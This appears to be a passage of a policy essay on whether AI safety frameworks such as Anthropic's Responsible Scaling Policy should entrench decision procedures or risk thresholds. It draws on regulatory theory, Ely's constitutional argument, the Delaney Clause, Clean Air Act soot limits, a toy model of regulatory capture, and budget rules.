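# Locking in Decision Procedures Instead of Risk Thresholds in AI Safety Policy

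## Procedures, thresholds and what it means to entrench them

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These risks are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research so much that nobody can supervise it. A framework usually contains thresholds, the danger levels at which extra protection becomes compulsory, and decision procedures, which set out who runs the tests, who approves a release and how much is made public. Procedural entrenchment means locking in the procedures while leaving the thresholds easier to revise.

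METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

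### If the model can do X

The early frameworks were built around rules of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as filters against misuse or security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI promised safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

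By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA state no capability thresholds, though all twelve frameworks address oversight and how the company will update the policy.

The weakness of an if-then promise is that the company that made it can rewrite it. The temptation will be greatest when the model is finished, the safeguard is late and a rival is about to launch. As recently as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic made that promise conditional. It would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

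Anthropic explains its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that it always intended the policy to be a living document. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly but held that it had broken promises people had relied on and had made later trust between companies and governments harder. Both can be right, because a lone pause may do little good and outsiders still can't plan around a promise that its maker may withdraw once keeping it becomes burdensome.

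### Threshold, procedure, entrenchment

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a required response begins. It may be numerical or verbal. METR notes that xAI and Magic put heavy emphasis on benchmark scores. Microsoft chose verbal thresholds because it wanted flexibility while risk assessment is still a young practice. Anthropic's basic weapons threshold is also verbal. It covers an AI system that can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

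A decision procedure is the set of steps, people and documents that a decision must go through, whatever its outcome. Anthropic uses one for its Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the risks of its models. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then approve it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

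Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than the same body's ordinary decisions. For example, a tennis club might set its annual fee by simple majority but require two thirds of its members to change how it votes. This is procedural entrenchment, because the voting procedure is harder to change than the fee. Anthropic's policy currently applies the same amendment rule, which requires board approval, to both thresholds and procedures.

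### A test for sorting clauses

Most clauses can be classified as substantive, if they fix an outcome, or procedural, if they fix how the developer must reach one. Where that is hard to tell, the test is whether two developers with the same model and the same test results could both obey the clause to the letter and still reach opposite conclusions about the model. If they could, the clause is procedural; otherwise, it is substantive. Nine clauses from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy are classified as follows.

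| Clause in version 3.4 | What it settles | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons call for heightened safeguards | Which models count as dangerous | Threshold, in words |
| Automated AI research counts as reached if, among other conditions, AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Which pace counts as dangerous | Threshold, with a number |
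| Protections against weapons misuse stay at least as robust as the present ones | The least protection allowed | Substantive minimum |
| Anthropic explains in each Risk Report whether, and why, benefits justify the risks | That the company gives reasons | Procedure |
| The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report that leans heavily on the risks rivals already pose | Who decides | Procedure |
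| The trust approves the choice of external reviewers | Who picks the critics | Procedure |
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | When the company must account for its models | Procedure with a number inside |
| With a highly capable model and a clear lead over rivals, Anthropic requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | That someone argues the case, and how good the case must be | Procedure with a standard inside |
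| External review is compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model | Who checks, and from what point | Procedure with a threshold as its switch |

The word "significantly" means the first row still requires some judgement, so two honest developers might disagree about whether a model near the threshold meets it. But their disagreement would be about what the model can do, and the clause fixes what happens once the threshold is met.

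The kind of rule Anthropic wrote does not determine how firmly the company is bound by it, since even a substantive clause can be only a recommendation. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and stricter recommendations for the whole industry in another, and it says it cannot commit to following the stricter ones unilaterally.

### Clauses that are both

A number in a procedure can go out of date, just as a number in a threshold can, because people find out that they chose it badly. This happened to Anthropic even with a reporting interval, which seems like an easy number to set. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished three days late, and says that its teams used the delay to draw out the model's abilities more thoroughly. In October 2024 the company extended the interval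 to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work.

A badly chosen number can also make a procedure useless. A developer that had to publish a report only once every ten years would still have a reporting duty, so anyone who entrenches such a duty also has to decide whether to entrench the interval. One workable compromise is to lock in a maximum interval and let the developer report more often. The same choice comes up throughout version 3.4, in which Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days and promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees.

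"Make a strong argument that risk is contained" is harder to classify, because making an argument is a procedure, but "strong" and "contained" are standards that nobody has defined. Anthropic chose this form deliberately, after finding that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". It also concedes that actors may have very different views of good risk assessment. In practice, whoever judges the argument sets the standard, and under version 3.4 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In a second post under the same title, thezvi concluded that a policy of flexibility and strong arguments, which the company can change at any time, ultimately depends on trust. Entrenching the duty to argue would secure very little unless the choice of judge were also entrenched.

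The last row of the table caused uncertainty in 2026. A model is "highly capable", for the purpose of compulsory external review, if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In its Risk Report of August 2026, the company estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than the doubling that the threshold requires. METR read the unredacted text and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, just short of doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". On 10 November Anthropic stated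 in a stock-market filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

METR carried out its review before Anthropic had declared the threshold met, so the external check still took place. But a lock on a procedure must also cover whatever triggers the procedure. Anthropic had reworded this threshold on 8 July, explaining that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". If only the review duty were entrenched, a less scrupulous developer could reword the threshold so that no model ever met it, and the duty would never apply.

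### Three proposals under one name

People who want to "lock in" a safety framework may have quite different things in mind.

The narrowest proposal entrenches only procedures. The developer must evaluate its models, publish its reasons and let outsiders review them, while thresholds and safeguards remain open to ordinary revision. Some existing rules already prescribe procedures without setting thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by constraining the form of the thresholds, though not their level. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

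A second proposal is to entrench both procedures and thresholds. Many readers took Anthropic's early policy this way, as a fixed promise to stop at a fixed point, although the company could always amend it. Entrenching both gives outsiders the most to rely on, but it also preserves any mistakes the drafters made.

An intermediate proposal is to entrench procedures plus a few substantive minimums. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law of roughly this kind in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, and a Japanese news report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), gives the details. Three are mainly procedural: risk assessments when training starts, when internal use starts and at release; tests and audits by government or accredited third parties; and independent evaluators with access close to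 an employee's. The other two limit what developers may do. A developer would have to wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Models above a given capability would have to meet corresponding safety and security standards, and the authorities could halt training or deployment if they didn't.

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to track the threat it had in mind more closely. The proposals differ in how easily it could make another such change. If only procedures were entrenched, Anthropic could do so at any time, as long as it evaluated, explained and submitted to review. If thresholds were entrenched too, such a correction would face the same obstacle as an attempt to abolish external review, and a threshold everyone knew was faulty might stay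 in force for months. If there were instead a minimum, such as a rule that protections may never fall below their present strength, Anthropic could reword the threshold freely but couldn't use the new wording to reduce protections below that level.

Somebody has to choose the minimum, and it too can become outdated. A floor at today's level of protection prevents backsliding but may be far too low for the models of two years from now. The right figure is also rarely obvious. Anthropic's own trial of the waiting period uses 14 days, a fraction of what Amodei wants the law to require.

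Whether entrenching procedures is worthwhile depends on whether they last and whether they change decisions. The case for durability is that a procedure stays fit for use when knowledge changes quickly, while a number does not. What happened to the three-month interval is already some evidence against the simplest form of that claim. As for the effect on decisions, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its adherence to its policy about once a year, but under the policy that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer could pass such a review every year even if the procedure had never changed any of its decisions.

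## The argument that a procedure outlasts a number

Suppose a regulator wants to limit how much an AI model may help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. She could set a maximum score on a particular biology test, or she could require developers to test every new model with the best methods available, publish the results and explain why they think release is safe. People who prefer to lock in the testing duty rather than the score usually rely on four claims.

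1. The maximum score depends on what experts knew on the day she wrote it. If they later find that the test rewards textbook recall and misses laboratory skill, the rule will allow and forbid the wrong models until somebody changes it.
2. The testing duty covers discoveries that nobody has made yet. When a better test appears, developers have to switch to it, and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite anything.
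3. People who will never agree on the score can still agree on the testing. Someone who thinks the models are harmless expects the tests to show it, and someone who thinks they are dangerous expects the opposite.
4. A rule that still serves its purpose gives people little reason to change it, so a procedure should need fewer amendments than a number and should last longer.

The point about the day of writing is hard to dispute. But the testing duty works only if someone competent decides which methods are best, and nothing in the list guarantees that developers will act on the results. The claims about agreement and amendment need evidence, some of which comes from the theory of regulation and some from American constitutional law.

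### Regulating how a firm plans

A law can prescribe the equipment a firm uses or limit the harm the firm causes. It can also require the firm to plan how to reduce the harm, and leave the contents of the plan largely to the firm. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this last approach and tried to work out when a government should prefer it.

One of their examples is meat inspection. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where they could control them and set a limit for each point. The plant also decides how often to check and what to do when it exceeds a limit. The department can inspect the records and take its own samples, but it doesn't choose the limits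 or approve the plan in advance. The plant therefore still uses many numerical limits, but it can change them when it buys new machinery, without waiting for a new regulation.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, planning rules work better than ordinary rules when the harm is hard or costly for the government to measure and firms differ from one another or change over time. If the harm is easy to measure, the government can simply limit it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe the technology.

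Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI belongs in that category. Their title contrasts a fixed barrier, which protects people without anyone's attention, with a leash, which gives the dog room to move but needs someone to hold it. In their example, a ban on racial variables in AI systems leaves a system able to learn to discriminate from postcodes, and may even stop developers from looking for the problem. A duty to search for discrimination and correct it would cover postcodes and any proxy that emerges later.

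Coglianese and Lazer base much of their case on the variety of AI, from self-driving cars to social media feeds to hiring software. That variety matters less for safety frameworks, which cover a few companies building rather similar models and a short list of extreme risks. For these frameworks, change over time is a better reason to fix a procedure instead of a number. The difficulty of measurement also supports the argument, but more for some quantities than for others. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so everyone relies on proxies, and some proxies are much better than others. METR and Anthropic could not settle from the figures whether AI research had doubled its pace, but an auditor could take an afternoon to count the employees with permission to copy a model's weights. By Coglianese and Lazer's logic, a fixed limit may be sensible for the number of those employees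 but a bad idea for the pace of research.

This approach still needs a threshold, because the law has to say which AI systems it covers. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking, as a first test, whether the law would regulate a human who did the same task. This threshold is put in words rather than numbers, and it will probably go out of date slowly because it mentions no particular technology. They also accept fixed rules for narrow, well-understood problems. For example, an AI braking system can take the same test as any other brake.

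A planning rule may also stay in force for decades and change nothing. In Coglianese and Lazer's small model of a firm's incentives, planning has a cost, and carrying out the plan brings the firm either a gain or a loss. Sometimes a firm would not plan voluntarily but, if made to, would find that the improvements paid for themselves. In such cases the law only needs to require planning. Massachusetts took this view of toxic chemicals. It required firms to plan how to use less of them but not to carry out the plans, and in one survey about 80 per cent of the facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects.

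If the improvements cost a firm more than it gains from them, it will plan and then do nothing unless the law also compels action. Coglianese and Lazer thought the most common case was probably a firm with no incentive to plan or to act. They also noticed that a firm required to carry out whatever improvements it discovers has a reason to avoid discovering expensive ones, or to hide them. An AI developer whose evaluation might delay a profitable release has the same reason. For such a developer, a duty to evaluate with no consequence attached would last mostly because it was easy to obey.

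A procedure is also harder to enforce than a number. An inspector can check a temperature limit with a thermometer, but Coglianese and Lazer concede that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous. If the rule stays vague, the legislature avoids having to amend it, but inspectors must decide case by case what it means.

### What the American constitution tried to freeze

John Hart Ely, a law professor, made the constitutional version of the argument. He wanted judges to protect fair participation in politics and to stop choosing society's values. *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely, 1978) set out the core of what became his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980).

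He uses an old tax case to show how a rule with no number in it can still limit a number. Early in the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court indicated that a state could not impose a tax on goods from other states unless it also imposed the tax on local goods. The Court set no ceiling on the tax and didn't need one, because local manufacturers had political influence and would resist a ruinous tax on themselves, which would also protect sellers from other states. Unlike a ceiling in dollars, the equal-treatment rule didn't need constant correction for inflation.

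The rule worked because the people who chose the level of the tax also bore its consequences. That is not generally true of AI developers. A company that sets a lax threshold gets the revenue from an early release, while most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no connection to the company. A procedure for AI has to include someone who stands to lose from a lax threshold and has enough power to object.

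Ely's evidence for durability is a survey of the whole constitution. He found that most of it concerns who decides and how, and that the few attempts to put a particular value beyond the reach of politics had mostly failed. The original text protected slavery, which ended in civil war. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol, and the country repealed it fourteen years later. Courts had read two other possible guarantees very narrowly, the freedom to make contracts without much state interference and an individual right to bear arms. Where a protected value did survive, Ely thought it was usually too obscure to cause trouble, too bound up with procedure to separate from it, or too widely accepted for anyone to object. The values that failed were conspicuous and precise enough to fight over, as a numerical risk threshold would be.

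Still, this evidence comes from a handful of clauses in one country's constitution, and Ely had to interpret several of them before he could count them. One regained force in 2008, when the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a gun. More importantly, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, has lasted since 1865. It is conspicuous and fairly precise, and Ely admits that it protects a value and that treating it as a rule about procedure would be artificial. A society can apparently lock in a value when hardly anyone is still willing to defend the alternative. This favours adding a few substantive minimums to a procedural lock, provided that almost nobody wants to dispute them.

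Ely's own list of amendments also counts against the claim that procedures need less amendment. He counted eleven between 1913 and the time of his writing. Five extended or strengthened the right to vote and three dealt with the eligibility and succession of presidents, so eight changed procedures. One allowed a federal income tax, and the other two were Prohibition and its repeal. This is partly to be expected, since a document that is mostly about procedure will mostly have procedural amendments. But the original procedures, which left out women, for instance, plainly needed amending.

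The record supports a narrower claim about reversal. The country has kept all eight procedural changes but repealed Prohibition. Amending a procedure usually meant extending it, whereas the dispute over alcohol left little option but repeal. This suggests that people will repair a good procedure in a safety framework rather than abandon it. Anthropic, for example, lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six but continued to evaluate.

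Ely's examples also don't prove that rules fail because they are detailed. Prohibition was precise, but it was also extremely hard to change, and we can't tell from a single case which of these made it fail. A detailed rule that is easy to amend might last very well, because people would correct the number before they came to hate the rule. If so, there are two ways to keep a rule up to date. Lawmakers can write it in general terms and rarely amend it, or write it in detail and amend it often. The second takes more effort, but everyone can see exactly what the rule requires at any time.

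### Can people choose a procedure without choosing values?

The best-known objection to Ely came from another constitutional scholar, Laurence Tribe, who argued in 1980 that nobody can choose a procedure without relying on substantive values. Whoever writes "everyone may vote" has already decided that each person's interests count and who "everyone" is.

Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This requirement is not neutral, because it assumes that benefits to some people can justify a risk of death to others who never agreed to it. Publishing the calculation will not satisfy a critic who rejects that assumption. The list of risks to evaluate also involves a choice, since a company that tests whether its models help people build weapons, but not whether they eliminate jobs, has decided which harm matters more for its framework.

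Ely had anticipated this kind of objection. He conceded in a footnote that one could call participation a value. He still insisted on the difference between placing a particular good beyond politics and ensuring that political decisions are made fairly. Michelman was still writing about Tribe's view of proceduralism 27 years later, in *The Not So Puzzling Persistence of the Futile Search* (2007).

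Tribe's objection refutes the claim that procedures are neutral, but the argument from durability does not depend on that claim. It requires only that the values behind the procedure be more widely shared, or slower to change, than the beliefs behind the number, and they often are. The rule "Test a model before you sell it" rests on the idea that a seller should look for dangers to other people. The rule "No model may score above 40 per cent on this test" rests on the same idea, plus the beliefs that the test measures something relevant and that the danger begins at about 40 per cent. It is much easier to find someone who shares the value but rejects the number than the reverse.

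The objection does limit how much agreement a procedure can attract. Developers and their critics may all welcome external review if the reviewers can only comment. If the reviewers can also block a release, people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable will disagree about who should hold the veto. So the procedures that are easiest to agree on may have the least effect, and a framework could be popular and long-lived because it changes so little.

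### How often can revision go wrong?

If honest people can correct a threshold, a company can also weaken it. A toy model shows how these weigh against each other.

Suppose the right threshold moves by *d* units a year as models and knowledge change. A regulator sets the threshold correctly and then locks it for five years. The threshold is off by *d* after one year, 2*d* after two, and 5*d* after five. The average of the five year-end errors is 3*d*.

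Now suppose that a procedure resets the threshold every year. After an honest revision, the error grows only to *d* before the next one. But with probability *q*, somebody with an interest in the result captures the revision, and the threshold is then wrong by 6 units. The expected error is (1 − *q*)*d* + 6*q*, which is smaller than 3*d* whenever *q* is below 2*d*/(6 − *d*).

| Yearly movement of the right threshold (*d*) | Average error of the locked number | The yearly procedure wins if capture is rarer than |
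|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | about 3.4% of revisions |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | about 18% |
| 1 | 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 6 | 100% |

In a fast-moving field, a locked number soon becomes wrong, so a procedure can do better than the number even if it is fairly corrupt. At *d* = 1, it still does better when almost two in five revisions are captured. When the right threshold hardly moves, honest revision has little to correct, so the procedure has to be nearly incorruptible. At *d* = 0.1, it does better only if no more than about one revision in thirty is captured. A threshold for help with a well-understood chemical weapon may be closer to the slow case, and one for automated AI research closer to the fast one.

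The units and the figure of 6 are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The length of the lock matters a great deal, because a number compares much better with the procedure when it expires early. If the regulator locked the number for two years instead of five, the number's average error at *d* = 1 would fall to 1.5, and the procedure would do better only if *q* were below 0.1.

The model is biased toward the procedure in two ways. First, it treats each year's revision as independent, but a company that has weakened a threshold will probably try to keep it weak. If a captured threshold stayed in place for the rest of the five years, the procedure would do better only if *q* were below about 0.17 at *d* = 1, or about 0.011 at *d* = 0.1. Second, the model counts one error of 6 as no worse than six errors of 1, which is hard to believe for catastrophic risks. If the damage grew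 with the square of the error, the original limits on *q* of 0.4 and 0.034 would fall to about 0.29 and 0.003.

However, the model assumes that the locked number was set honestly, and companies lobby over first drafts too. If they were just as likely to capture the original drafting, and left the number equally wrong for all five years, the procedure would do better at every positive speed of change. The model also leaves out the possibility that honest experts misjudge the right threshold, and the value to outsiders of a number they can plan around.

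Its most serious omission is the probable connection between *d* and *q*. When AI improves quickly, thresholds go out of date sooner, and companies are also more tempted to abuse the revision process because they are under pressure to release the next model before a rival does. An outsider who sees only the old and new thresholds can't easily tell whether a revision was necessary or abusive. For example, the wording alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's July change to its threshold for automated AI research was an honest correction or a convenient one.

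## Older laws that fixed a number and older laws that fixed a procedure

AI safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, too short a time to show whether a locked number or a locked procedure works better over the long run. Food law, air pollution law and public budgeting have records of thirty to almost seventy years. In 1958 the United States banned food additives that cause cancer, effectively setting a limit of zero. Its air pollution law instead fixes how and when officials must review the limits, and leaves the numbers open. Governments have used both fixed numbers and fixed procedures to try to control their own deficits.

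### The zero limit

The Delaney Clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress wrote a similar clause for colourings in 1960. There was a good case for such a rule, because nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe, and a regulator who is allowed to accept a small risk will spend years arguing with manufacturers about how small it has to be.

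Chemists typically measured residues in parts per million in the 1950s, but by the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less. The clause therefore became stricter without anyone amending it, because a trace that no laboratory could have detected in 1958 could make the same food illegal thirty years later.

Scientists also got better at estimating how small the risk from some of these traces was. The FDA calculated that one colouring, Orange No. 17, carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion. It tried to approve the colouring, arguing that so small a risk was no risk in practice. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause didn't allow this.

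The clause had its oddest results with pesticides. It covered residues that became concentrated in processed food but not residues on raw crops, so a chemical could be legal on a tomato and illegal in ketchup. Older pesticides that nobody had tested properly stayed in use, while a newer, safer one could be rejected because a modern test had found a tiny risk. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, called this the "Delaney paradox" in a 1987 report. In 1996, 38 years after the clause became law, Congress unanimously took pesticide residues out of it. Congress replaced the zero limit on those residues with a verbal standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from all exposure combined, usually with an extra tenfold safety margin for children. The new law also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine every existing limit within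 ten years.

Saccharin was exempted much faster. The FDA moved to ban it in 1977 after rats fed saccharin developed bladder tumours. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and within months Congress passed a law to keep it on sale with a warning label.

The clause is still in force for other additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye that had caused tumours in male rats at high doses. The agency said the dye caused cancer in those rats through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people who ate it. The clause required the withdrawal anyway. The FDA had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 because of the same finding, but left it in food for another 35 years. It acted after consumer groups filed a petition in 2022, so even an absolute limit needed somebody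 to start a procedure.

The Delaney Clause shows that a fixed limit can stay in force long after most of the science behind it is out of date. But the limit stopped matching the danger, and Congress corrected this only where farmers or dieters had enough political influence to demand it. The clause's defenders can reply that it did what they wanted in 2025, when petitioners got a dye banned from food without having to prove that it had harmed anyone. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks regulators give in too easily.

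Better methods find more when testing AI models, just as they do when testing food. Testers who give a model better tools, or spend longer on it, may find a dangerous ability in a model that passed last year's test. A rule that no model may give any help with a biological weapon would tighten with every such improvement, and could end up covering models that give no more help than a textbook. An excessive ban on a red dye can stand for decades because manufacturers can do without the dye, but a ban that covered every model able to discuss biology would be more like the saccharin ban, and its opponents would probably try to repeal it just as quickly.

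### Fifteen, twelve, nine

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set national limits on common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with a margin of safety. A 1977 amendment requires the agency to review the science and the limits thoroughly every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, conducts its own review and makes recommendations. The head of the agency makes the final decision but must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. In the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the latest ruling on these limits, Judge Ginsburg called the five-year duty "an action-forcing device" that keeps the limits from falling too far behind the evidence.

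Fine particles, often called soot, are one of these pollutants. Breathing them is linked to heart attacks and asthma. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, covers most of the history of the annual limit, which the EPA first set in 1997.

| Year of decision | Annual limit, in micrograms per cubic metre | Years since the last decision | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
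| 1997 | 15 | – | First limit for fine particles |
| 2006 | 15 (kept) | 9 | Advisers had asked for stronger protection |
| 2012 | 12 | 6 | Partly the result of a court order |
| 2020 | 12 (kept) | 8 | Advisers disagreed with one another |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 | Advisers agreed that 12 was too high |

No regular review of this limit finished within five years. The 2024 decision came early, but it was a revision outside the normal cycle. The delay after 2006 was especially bad. According to an advocacy release carried by Common Dreams (2011), the agency kept the limit at 15 against its advisers' recommendation, still had not revisited it after a 2009 court ruling, and then missed the next five-year deadline. Health and environmental groups gave notice that they would sue. Esworthy (2015) notes in *Air Quality*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the move to 12 was partly a response to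 a court order and a consent agreement.

Those lawsuits depended on people who wanted the review to happen. In 2026 several reviews of air limits are again overdue, but hardly anyone is suing. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), environmental groups are holding back because they expect the present EPA to reach a result they would dislike. The deadlines are still legally binding, but they go largely unenforced while the people entitled to sue prefer the existing limits.

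The 2020 and 2024 decisions also show how much freedom the procedure leaves officials. Both heads of the agency had to protect health with a margin of safety, and both relied on studies comparing illness and death with average local pollution. In 2020 the EPA averaged the pollution levels across the studies, got 13.5 micrograms, and concluded that a limit of 12 was low enough. In 2024 it took the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below that. Switching from the middle of the range to the bottom would have lowered the limit considerably by itself.

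New evidence mattered too. Several studies had appeared after the cut-off for the 2020 review, some with better methods for separating the effect of soot from other causes of illness. The committee, which had been split before, now agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, although a majority favoured 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. Most of its members were new, but two had served on the earlier committee, and one of those had supported 12 before changing position. That is weak evidence that the advice changed because the science did, and not only because the government had picked other advisers.

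### Who sits on the committee

The government had picked other advisers. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that in the years before the 2020 decision, the EPA disbanded a specialist panel that had traditionally helped with such reviews. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the whole committee and appointed a new one, including two of the dismissed members, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed everybody again. Inside Climate News reported in *Reset or Purge?* that some members of the agency's advisory boards still had two or three years left to serve. The EPA said it wanted to reverse the politicisation of the boards under the previous government.

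The seats then stayed empty for more than a year. In March 2026 the agency named a chair and six members, whose employers include a steelmaker, a producer of carbon black and two state pollution agencies (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members*, 2026). None of the appointees is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee (Reilly and Guillén, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, 2026).

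Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer's comment, offers a plausible reason for all this. Judges give the committee's advice so much weight that a limit which follows it is very likely to survive in court, so the seats are worth fighting over. The comment also raises the possibility that judges will eventually stop trusting a committee that every new president replaces.

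Each administration kept the committee, as the law required, but changed its membership. An AI law that required external review but let the developer, or a newly elected government, replace the reviewers at will would be open to the same treatment. Fixed terms are not enough unless the law also forbids ending them early. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by requiring its managers to get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval when they choose external reviewers.

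### An agency that could not drop its own limit

The strongest evidence for the procedure comes from the past year. By 2025 the EPA no longer wanted the limit of 9. It first told the court that it would write a new rule, which would have meant publishing a proposal, taking comments and defending a different number on health grounds. In November 2025 it asked the judges to strike the limit down instead. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this request as a way to avoid the ordinary rule-making process.

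The court refused unanimously in June 2026. The agency, industry groups and several states had argued that every revision needed the kind of thorough review the law requires every five years, and that the 2024 revision hadn't had one. The judges held that the duty to do a thorough review applies only to the regular five-year reviews. They reasoned that the agency couldn't respond promptly to an important new study if every early revision had to cover all the science.

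This leaves the EPA with a limit it dislikes and can remove only by following the required steps, but it also makes those steps easier for everyone. As a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) observed, the present EPA too can now reopen the limit early without a thorough review. A government that wants to loosen a limit can also use a shortcut made for urgent tightening, unless the law treats the two differently.

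The limit of 9 is therefore in force, but it has had little effect so far. States must write cleanup plans only after the EPA identifies the areas that exceed the limit, and the EPA missed its legal deadline for doing that in February 2026. In July a federal judge in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). The agency appealed (Lotshaw, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*, 2026), but on 2 October it also gave notice of its intended list of areas (EPA, *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*). Business groups and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026), and those petitions were still unresolved on 17 November (Jones,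 *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026). Some states may also ask the EPA to disregard readings from a common type of monitor that seems to read too high.

Over nearly thirty years, the EPA has lowered the limit twice under this procedure and never raised it. That is a better record than the drift-and-capture model would suggest for a slowly changing danger, given how often governments replaced the advisers. But the review schedule is only part of the reason, because the Clean Air Act also fixes a goal. The EPA may consider only health when it sets the limit, and states consider cost and feasibility later, when they work out how and how fast to comply. If the law had allowed the EPA to balance health against cost, the 2020 decision to keep the limit at 12 would have been easier to defend, and the 2024 decision would have been easier to undo.

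AI companies generally don't separate the two questions. Anthropic, for example, weighs benefits and dangers in a single judgement in its Risk Reports. An AI law could follow the American arrangement and require the threshold to depend on danger alone, leaving cost for the choice of safeguards. Legislators would have to write such a law carefully, because they would be making the kind of value choice that Tribe said nobody could avoid.

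### Deficit limits and the people who write budgets

Suppose a cabinet has ten ministers, and each minister's voters pay a tenth of all taxes. One minister wants a project that costs £100 million and is worth £30 million to her voters. They would pay only £10 million of the cost, so she asks for the project, although the country would lose £70 million. If all ten ministers do the same, each group of voters gets £30 million of benefits and pays £100 million. Economists call this a common-pool problem, and it is one explanation of why governments overspend.

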